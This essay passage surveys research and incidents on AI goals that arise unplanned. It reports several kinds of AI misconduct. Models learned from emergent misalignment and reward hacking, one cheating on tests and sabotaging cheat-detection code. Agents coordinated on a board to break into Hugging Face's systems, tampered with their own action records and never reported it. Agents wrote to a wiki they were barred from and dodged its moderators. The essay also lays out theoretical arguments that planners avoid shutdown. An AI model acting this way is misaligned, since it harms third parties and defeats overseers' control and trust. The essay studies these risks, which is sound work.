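Whether self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the rules of the environment. In a version of the programming language Forth, a single byte could copy itself to the next string, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself, even after billions of executions.

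The simplest self-copying programs don't have copying as a goal, if the test is whether they can go round an obstacle. When something blocks the instruction that such a program uses to copy, the program keeps failing in the same way, and in that respect it is more like the ball at the bottom of the hill than the dog.

A population of copiers can look more purposeful. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) simulated about half a million 32-byte programs for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The copiers that usually took over relied on an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When the researchers removed it and similar instructions, copiers that moved one byte at a time in a loop took over instead. This happened because programs that copied better displaced those that copied worse, without any program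 searching for an alternative.

The experiment also rewarded programs for correctly evaluating a polynomial, such as a quadratic expression. A right answer raised a program's chance of meeting another program from 0.3 to 1. The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, so the number of problems solved fell as these copiers spread. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of problems solved rose again.

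In another version, Cicala and colleagues penalised long calculations. Programs then evolved that could distinguish the arithmetic test from an ordinary meeting and did less work during the test. Nobody had intended them to recognise the test. Behaving differently in different situations is a small step towards having a goal.

If selection like this ever produced clever agents, they might care about whatever had led to copies in the past rather than about copying itself. For example, they might want to hold on to memory or stop other programs from overwriting them. Zador and LeCun's argument would then count against their own conclusion, because these agents would have ancestors and could have a survival instinct. Some of their wants might be familiar to us, as a crow's desire for food is. But they would have no reason to be fond of people, or of one another unless cooperation had helped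 them spread. This is speculation for now, since the existing programs can evaluate a polynomial but are not clever agents.

### Two objectives with the same score

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues explained how a learned optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser, might arise. Training searches for weights that score well on the developers' objective. If the task requires planning, the search may find a network that also works by searching, with an objective of its own. Training scores only the network's behaviour, so it cannot check whether that objective matches the developers'.

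A game from a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows how the objectives can differ. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earns a point and uses up a key. The training levels have twice as many chests as keys, so the agent should pick up every key it can find.

For simplicity, suppose an agent can take six actions in each level, and each action is either picking up a key or opening a chest. One agent aims to open chests and picks up only the keys it needs. Another prefers keys and opens chests only when no keys are left.

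| Level | Agent with the goal of opening chests | Agent that likes keys best |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | 3 keys, then 3 chests: 3 points | 3 keys, then 3 chests: 3 points |
| Afterwards: 6 keys, 3 chests | 3 keys, then 3 chests: 3 points | 6 keys, no chests: 0 points |

In training the agents act identically and earn the same score, so a million more levels of the same kind wouldn't reveal a difference. Which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues found that real agents leaned towards keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agents kept picking up keys they had no use for.

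In another of the games, a coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin afterward, the agent often ran straight past it to the right-hand end. This happened much less often when they put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels. Developers can fix a mismatch like this if they think of it in time.

These experiments don't show that the networks were searching through plans, so they may not have been learned optimisers in Hubinger's sense. A network could just have a simple habit of heading for keys. But it reached keys in unfamiliar mazes with different layouts, which is enough to say it had a modest goal, and nobody wrote that goal into it. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that a network clever enough to know it was in training might scheme to keep the training algorithm from changing its objective.

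### Preferences that nobody specified

Keys and coins are a long way from the language models that people now use. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for unplanned values in those models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly gave a model two outcomes and asked which it preferred, then tried to find a single scale of value that would account for all its choices. In their model, each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is:

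*P* = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

Here Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time. No such scale will fit the choices well if the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

The larger a language model was, the better a single scale fitted its choices, and large models also tended to agree with one another. Some of their values were ones no developer would have asked for. The researchers compared different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones.

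Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell disputed such findings in another 2025 paper, *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' answers to questions about values could change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the question's format. When they added a neutral option to the comparison of lives, GPT-4o usually chose it.

Forced choices can make an arbitrary rule look like a strong preference. Suppose someone must repeatedly choose which of two strangers should live. She might go by alphabetical order just to get it over with. Her answers would be perfectly consistent, and an analyst would conclude that she cared deeply about people whose names come early in the alphabet.

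A model can also choose an outcome on a questionnaire without steering towards it. *Utility Engineering* gives good evidence that training can leave unintended regular patterns in a model's choices, but much weaker evidence that a model would make any effort to save the Japanese life.

### From insecure code to villainy

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. When they then asked the model about other things, about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious or otherwise alarming, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Its answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans and, in response to a question about whom it would invite to dinner, the names of leading Nazis.

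This is called emergent misalignment, and one of the controls suggests that it depends on whether the insecure code would be sabotage in context. When the user in the training examples explained that the code was for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming malicious in general.

OpenAI researchers followed this up a few months later by examining the models' internal activity, and found a pattern that was stronger in the misaligned ones. In ordinary text, the same pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Training one misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to restore its good behaviour. These results fit the idea that further training selects a persona from those the model learned from human writing.

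In both studies, people had chosen bad examples on purpose. An Anthropic study from November 2025 came closer to an accident, although the researchers had first given the model documents describing cheats it could use on programming tasks. They then let it learn to cheat on tasks like those in the company's real training, for instance by making a program quit early so that it seemed to pass its tests. As the cheating spread, the model began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

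The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Reward alone doesn't easily explain this, because the model earned points for the same tricks both times. The difference seems to come from what cheating means in human writing, where someone who breaks the rules in one place often breaks them elsewhere, but cheating with permission doesn't count as breaking the rules.

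So a goal that nobody planned can still resemble a human one, in this case that of a stock villain. It can also be inconsistent. Betley's model gave ordinary answers most of the time, and stating that AIs should rule isn't the same as trying to make them rule. The sabotage is better evidence because the model acted. But all these models had first learned from human writing. The maze agents had no villains to learn from, and they ended up seeking keys.

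### Squirrels and barn painters

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the liking for keys to be the better guide to what a superintelligent AI would want. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to their 2025 book, starts with the example of squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, and it probably doesn't know winter is coming. It would do better if it wanted descendants and planned accordingly, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive winter without one. Natural selection produced the urge first because it was simpler.

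People like sugar because sweetness was a workable sign of nourishment when the sweetest food around was fruit. It stopped being one when people began making foods like doughnuts. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training works in a similar way, strengthening whatever most easily improves behaviour at the time. They suspect that chatbots flatter people because the training data doesn't separate "help the user" from "get the user to say you helped". The tendency to flatter then persists even when the user is losing touch with reality.

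Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* about an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might like bright colours, smooth arm movements, the owner's approving looks, or some mixture of these. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted. If the AI became much cleverer and had more options, it might find better ways to get smooth arm movements than painting barns.

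Yudkowsky and Soares think people have already departed in a similar way from what evolution selected them for. Sperm and egg banks could give a donor hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone donates. They once ran an online poll asking whether people would pay $1 for a superbeing to arrange the birth of a million children, each carrying one of the payer's chromosomes. They equate this with having 21,739 children, by dividing a million by 46. A child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so about 43,000 would be fairer. Almost half of the roughly 1,500 respondents turned the offer down. Yudkowsky and Soares say not to take the poll too seriously.

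Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restates their case as an argument in three steps:

1. AIs made by anything like today's methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. What such an AI wants most will be a world that is worth almost nothing by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and get what it wants most.

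He has some doubts about the first step. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are during pretraining, before developers start to shape its behaviour, so those concepts can become its motives. He also complains that some people treat every bizarre episode as evidence of an alien mind but give no weight to long stretches of good behaviour. He still thinks the first step could well be true, and mentions transcripts in which an OpenAI model, reasoning about whether to cheat, kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions".

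Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what follows from the strangeness. Small flaws in an AI's values could ruin everything if we let it do whatever it liked with the universe, but he thinks we should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. For that, the important motives are the ones that make it refuse to deceive people or seize power. Like a person's refusal to steal, these motives are about its own actions and don't depend on what it would like the world to be in a thousand years. The AI could refuse for reasons no human would have, as long as it refused every time it had a chance to deceive people or seize power.

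In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith compared this to software that recognises pictures. Someone can tamper with a photograph of a gorilla so that the software labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The software recognises pictures in an alien way but is still reliable enough for a lot of real work. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has shown that slightly wrong motives would spoil an AI's obedience the way slightly wrong values might spoil a universe.

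The evidence so far supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs develop drives nobody planned. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings might have been partly to blame. The evidence gives much less support to their claim that these drives will be strange. Flattery, cheating and playing the villain are human failings, and Carlsmith notes that recent models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons people can understand. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour in conditions similar to training is little evidence of how a cleverer AI with new options would behave. They may be right, since the maze agents looked faultless until the mazes changed. If they are, the behaviour of present models can't do much to confirm their prediction either.

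Carlsmith's comparison with picture software has a weakness too, because a photograph doesn't look for ways to fool the software. Suppose an AI has a thousand possible ways to seize power and its scruples rule out all but one. It would refuse 999 times out of 1,000 if it came across one of them by chance, but if it had a goal that power would serve and checked all of them, it would find the exception every time. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, so his hopes depend a good deal on building AIs with no long-term goals except those that follow from their instructions. He also grants that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in machines smarter than us. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and says he was speaking only for himself.

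His reply also assumes that somebody has trained the AI to follow instructions and checked that it does, which nobody did for the copiers in the soup. A language model that escaped human control might still follow instructions at first, and its descendants would probably keep doing so for as long as it helped them spread.

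## Could an intelligence form from many interacting programs?

Every undesigned AI considered so far has been a single program, even if it competed with thousands of others. An older idea is that a mind might form from the interactions between programs and belong to the whole network rather than to any one program.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the idea famous in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise, one of which was that a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including a very large collective of AI agents.

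Writers had been calling the connected world a "global brain" since the 1980s. In 1996 Johan Bollen and Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, proposed rules that might make the web cleverer by letting it learn from its readers. A link would grow stronger whenever someone followed it. If many readers went from a page on coughs to one on lungs and then to one on asthma, the web would add a direct link from coughs to asthma. Brain cells that often fire one after another strengthen their connections in a roughly similar way.

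In the New Scientist article *Unknown internet 2*, Brooks (2009) asked whether the internet could become self-aware. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told him it might already have a degree of consciousness. Heylighen described consciousness as mechanisms that control which of the brain's processes get the most resources, so the internet would need better control mechanisms but no great leap to become conscious. He thought this could happen within a decade if people put as much effort into it as into social networking sites. People did not put in that effort, so the following decade did not test his prediction.

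Consciousness aside, the comparison between interacting programs and a brain is based on both being networks whose parts store information and pass it on, but being connected in this way explains very little about thinking. During a major epileptic seizure, a brain has the same wiring as an hour earlier and its cells are signalling intensely, but the person can't think.

Suppose a hundred programs on a fast network are searching for the four-digit code to a lock. If they all start at 0000 and count upwards, they take as long as one program would, up to 10,000 tries each. If they divide the labour so that each tries a different hundred codes, they finish within 100 tries each. They also need a shared memory of which codes have been tried, so that if one program crashes, another can continue from where it stopped. Now suppose one program detects that the lock clicks whenever a digit is right.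 It can find the code in at most 40 tries, ten for each digit, but the others benefit only if there is selection, meaning that they drop their own method and copy the better one. A faster network makes division of labour, shared memory and selection easier, but it doesn't provide any of them by itself.

### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the AI industry is now supplying what the old networks lacked. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower AI agents rather than in any single agent, an idea they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Each agent is typically a language model that can use software tools, such as a web browser.

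In a patchwork of agents, an agent that can't do a job passes it to one with the right skill or tools. If no agent has the skill, the agents break the job into smaller ones, restate it, or work on it together. Each agent has limited knowledge and can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, but the network can work around the limits of any one agent.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A organises the work and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary.

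Although that example shows well how programs can share work, it is a poor example of unplanned emergence because somebody had to build A. A also needs knowledge of what goes into a financial report, so much of the intelligence may be in the organiser. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork of programs that nobody assembles on purpose. They think one could form without a central organiser if agents can find one another and borrow or buy one another's skills. It might grow gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for handing out tasks.

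The economic argument is that a top model is too expensive for most jobs. Suppose it costs $1 a task, a small specialist costs 5 cents, and specialists can do 950 of a company's 1,000 tasks. Sending everything to the top model costs $1,000. If a routing program sorts the tasks for a cent each, the company pays $10 for sorting, $47.50 for the specialists and $50 for the top model, or about $108 in total. Tomašev and colleagues expect savings of this kind to produce a large market of specialised agents and demand for programs that combine them. General intelligence would then be spread across the many programs in that market rather than contained in one new machine.

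For the prediction to hold, agents need common standards for exchanging messages and finding out what other agents can do, which companies have begun to provide. Handing work over also has to be cheap. If each hand-over in the example took a dollar of someone's time, a routine task would cost $1.05 and the company would go back to using one model for everything. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and computers, which raised productivity only after firms had spent years reorganising around them.

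Errors are another obstacle. If each agent does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time and nothing checks the results, a chain of four gets everything right about 81 per cent of the time and a chain of twenty only 36 per cent. A network of narrow agents therefore needs some that can spot one another's mistakes. This is harder when the agents are all copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues also seem right to count shared origins as an advantage, since copies are less likely to work against each other.

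Tomašev and colleagues published their argument in December 2025. Single models have since become able to handle much longer tasks, so a patchwork is now less likely to reach general intelligence before any single model does. There is still a reason for one to form, since a specialist model will still cost less than a general one. A patchwork might also include people. If a network of agents set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as moving a crate, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

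### An aim that no member holds

A patchwork could be very capable without having any goal of its own. For example, the wheat market has no goal, but it produces a price that reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know and that no single trader could work out. A company, by contrast, usually does have goals. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to form both kinds of collective. For the kind with goals, they draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) argues that a group can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members.

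An intelligence can form from many interacting programs simply through voting. Suppose three programs run a port. They vote separately on whether bigger ships are coming, whether the port can afford to dig a second channel, and whether the seabed is safe to dig. Their rules commit them to digging the channel if all three answers are yes.

| | Bigger ships are coming | The port can afford it | The seabed is safe | So, dig? |
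|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Program B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Program C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each program concludes that the port shouldn't dig, but the port now aims to dig. If it hires a dredging firm, and looks for another when the first goes bankrupt, it is pursuing an outcome that no program favours.

The programs could vote directly on whether to dig, and the answer would be no. But then the port would officially hold that all three conditions are met, that it must dig if they are met, and that it won't dig. A group that contradicts itself like this can't plan or keep a contract for long. List and Pettit conclude that to act consistently, a group must sometimes let its earlier judgements override its members' present views.

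Majority votes on three separate statements can accept all three even when most of the programs reject at least one, and this needn't be rare. If each program answered each question by tossing a coin, the majority would accept all three statements one time in eight. In about two thirds of those cases, at most one program would accept all three, so a direct vote on the three together would have gone the other way. In about 9 per cent of them, no program would accept all three. Copies of one model would agree more often than coin tosses, which would make such splits less common. A collection of programs with no procedure for reaching a joint decision wouldn't have a joint aim.

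### The message board of July 2026

The closest thing to a real case is an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and from records of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the work.

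OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. The test's creators estimate that the code can't be obtained through that flaw in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, which makes many of the tasks impossible. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with a fixed amount of computing, and intended them all to work alone.

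On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found it could leave notes where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The agents soon took on different roles. The one that started the board was using up its budget, so the next morning it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer became the chief organiser. It gave out hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all those assigned on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had done work that originated with this organiser.

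The agents also developed conventions. On 9 July one agent set up a mailbox for replies, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent set up its own because it was having trouble with the number of messages. Other agents wrote to that one, and the practice spread. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and owner to avoid spoiling one another's work on shared equipment. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published keys for signing messages, so that readers could check who had sent each message.

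The conventions didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request data, and it obeyed when another agent vetoed the email on ethical grounds.

So the board provided what the programs with the lock needed, starting with a shared memory. The organisers divided the labour, and useful habits such as mailboxes spread while others died out. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Nobody has tested this by giving one agent the combined budget of 1,200 agents.

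For some of the research, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that might crash their runs or make their tasks impossible to pass. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective," and in the end it appears to have gone ahead, citing "continuity and fairness". But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments backed out when its own turn came, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

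The agents did all this to pass a test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without using the intended flaws. They didn't submit them because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. This mistaken belief spread through their shared memory as efficiently as their discoveries did. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, and any of these agents could have got full marks by submitting the code. But an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others what had happened.

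The agents spent several days breaking into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about the scorer, and some also tampered with the records of their own actions.

By List and Pettit's standard, the board is a mixed case. An AI system classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack at its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group, so nearly all of them already had the aim that the group pursued. But no agent had started out aiming to break into Hugging Face, and an agent that ended its own run for the sake of the others gave up its chance of passing. In those respects, the group's aims differed from those its members began with.

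The group also relied heavily on a few members. Activity fell sharply after many agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. They included the attack's most important coordinators. But after 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice of signing messages.

### When the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. It locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July and announced the breach three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by a system of autonomous AI agents but says the company didn't know which model was behind it.

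OpenAI took longer. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that it contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July it identified an attack on its own internal software store and linked it to the cyber-security tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised the two companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face had known about the attack for a week without identifying the attacker, which had been running on OpenAI's computers.

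### A German wiki

On 4 September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit AI safety research group, described an earlier case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a German-language site that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. Many of the agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and nearly all the edits came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses.

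These agents had the harmless task of looking up facts on the web, usually for five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for a question it hadn't seen before. OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to write on it. They found a way to write anyway, and because many had the same questions, an agent could save a lot of time by reading another's answers.

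The first successful posts date from 24 May. On 16 June the agents began to message one another in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits in a week. The site's moderators deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). On 19 June an agent detected that the moderators were deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ". Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI first looked at the wiki on 21 June, and a day later the posts almost stopped.

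Nightingale's researchers could read only what the agents had posted, not private reasoning like that available to the July investigators, so they know much less about the agents' motives. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the agents shared tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, but Mynavi News reports that the posts contained no confirmed sign of concealment or malice. The backup page doesn't resolve this disagreement, since an agent might make one to defy the moderators or just to save its notes.

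OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. The researchers think that the wiki agents and the July agents were separate groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, sees a connection between them, because the July agents started their messages with "zz", which he thinks came from the wiki. If he is right, a habit passed from one group of agents to another, perhaps through training or another message board. But people often put "zz" before a name to send it to the bottom of a list, and two groups of similar models could have each learned to do this from people.

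Mowshowitz makes the stronger point that nobody had asked the wiki agents to attack anything, yet they built a message board and used it to cheat. The July agents, by contrast, were taking a hacking test, so a reader might attribute their behaviour to instructions to hack.

### How unplanned, and how human?

Nobody at OpenAI specified a message board, a chief organiser or an attack on another company, so in that sense both groups emerged unplanned. But people had set up the conditions by running huge numbers of agents side by side, giving many of them identical tasks and, in July, giving some of them impossible tasks. One researcher also told the July investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they so readily took orders from strangers on the board. The investigators didn't look into this because OpenAI had limited their review to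 seven questions about the incident, none of which asked how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also removed some details of the main model's training from the investigators' report.

The July board was foreseeable. OpenAI says in its own technical report that agents were using the software store in May to communicate in unexpected ways. Its staff had apparently seen the wiki by 21 June. On 4 July agents overloaded the software store, and it failed. OpenAI replaced it two days later, which erased the messages there. OpenAI approved a new round of tests on 7 July, and agents started the main board the following evening.

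The agents' behaviour often looks human. They thanked one another, apologised for false alarms and complained when someone ignored a HOLD. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many people have justified their actions the same way. Human writing includes many conversations between colleagues, so it isn't surprising that models trained on it wrote like colleagues once they were working on a project together.

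Some of the likeness may have come from the problems they faced. Any group that shares equipment needs a way to stop its members from undoing one another's work, and a mailbox is a sensible answer to an overcrowded notice board. Two agents seem to have invented mailboxes separately, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than crows and apes both making tools, because the two agents may have been copies of the same model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

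The July group was also an odd patchwork because so many of its agents were copies. Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents with complementary skills, but the July agents had almost the same skills and differed mainly in their tasks, what they had found out and how much budget they had left. Unlike in most human organisations, an agent's role could depend on how long it had left to run. An agent with a large budget could become an organiser, and one whose budget was nearly gone was a likely candidate for a dangerous experiment.

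The agents also differed from people in that none of them reported the attack. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human. Some of these thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. If 700 people were involved in a plot and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of informing on the others, the chance that nobody would inform would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Copies of a model aren't independent. If one of them doesn't see reporting as an option, most of the others probably won't either, so adding more copies gives much less protection than adding more people would.

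There is also reason for caution about the picture of a busy, well-organised team. The investigators had too much material to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated they were. The message counts are fairly solid because they come from simple text searches, but the figure of 700 attackers and most of the findings about motives come from the model's interpretation of the transcripts.

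David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also objected to the terms of the review. He told Nolan that outside investigators depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access, and that dozens of properly independent people should have had as much time as they needed.

Even a perfect investigation would not show how programs with no human background would behave, because every agent on both boards had learned from human writing. The agents could work together within minutes because they all read English and knew what a veto was. The random programs in the soup started without that knowledge, and the ones that succeeded overwrote their neighbours.

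## What would such an AI do first?

People gave the agents on OpenAI's message boards their tasks, and those tasks explain much of what the agents did. If nobody designed an AI, people might not know what it was trying to do, or whether it was trying to do anything. Some researchers think they could still predict a good deal about how it would begin, because they expect it to pursue instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other goals. Similarly, someone packing for a trip without knowing the destination will take money and a passport, because both are useful almost everywhere.

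### The chess robot and the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its makers were careful, it would resist being turned off, copy itself and acquire resources. It wouldn't need to fear death to do these things, because a robot that is off plays no more chess, a copy can carry on if the original breaks, and extra computers let it search more moves. When he presented the paper, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

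Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, because nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have good reason to do it. He lists five instrumental goals and gives exceptions to them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in existence | The agent can then go on working towards its goal | Copies would do the work just as well |
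| Keep the same final goal | A later self with another goal would work for something else | Others will trust it only if it adopts the goal of keeping promises |
| Become more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It can get expert advice more cheaply |
| Improve technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Development costs more than it saves |
| Acquire resources | Almost every project needs matter and energy | Rivals already hold them |

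Bostrom cites the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches permanently and digests part of its own brain. He also argues that giving an AI a modest goal doesn't guarantee that it will behave modestly. An AI that wanted to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could check repeatedly that it had made 32.

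If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a newly formed AI would probably start by finding out where it was and what it could do, because an agent can't guard its off switch until it knows it has one.

Their reasoning applies only to an agent that has a lasting goal, plans ahead and knows something about its own situation. An ordinary chess program lacks that knowledge. It may search millions of positions, but they are all chess positions, and no chess move can stop someone from unplugging it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a university blog post, argues that such a program's goals mean nothing outside the search space its makers defined, however much computing power it gets. This objection doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, but only because he assumed from the start that it acts in the world.

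Omohundro also expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off. He thought an AI would repair such faults until it behaved as if it were maximising a single score. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that no real agent has enough computing power to work out the best action exactly. An AI that didn't start out as a maximiser might also decide that becoming one was dangerous, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything that isn't part of its score.

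### Two doors and four places

Suppose a robot is standing in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a cupboard, where it will switch off for good. The other leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can settle in any one of them. We don't know how it values these four places, so we assume each is equally likely to be its favourite. A robot that plans well will then go into the hall three times in four, because three of the four places are there. If the hall had 99 rooms, it would do so 99 times in 100.

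For this to work, the robot has to look ahead, but it doesn't have to dislike being off. If it cared only about the next place it would stand, it would compare the cupboard with the hall itself and choose each half the time.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. They started with any set of values for places and shuffled which place had which value. If one action's options include a copy of every option another action offers, then under certain conditions at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other.

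They also gave a definition of the power an agent has in a state *s*:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*(*s*) is the total reward a perfect planner would collect from then on, and the average is over all the values the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the robot values each place at a random number between 0 and 1, its power is 1/2 in the cupboard, because one random number averages 1/2. Its power in the hall is 3/4, because the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4.

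Turner and colleagues conclude that a perfect planner with a long view will tend to avoid shutdown for most of the rewards it might have. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result for a small environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent could stay permanently. In that environment, at least three quarters of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown, as in the robot's case. For Pac-Man, the paper suggests that perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

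These results answer part of Zador and LeCun's argument that a machine without our evolutionary history would have no survival instinct. Even without that instinct, the machine might avoid being switched off, just because being off would prevent it from achieving most goals it could have.

### Real goals aren't shuffled

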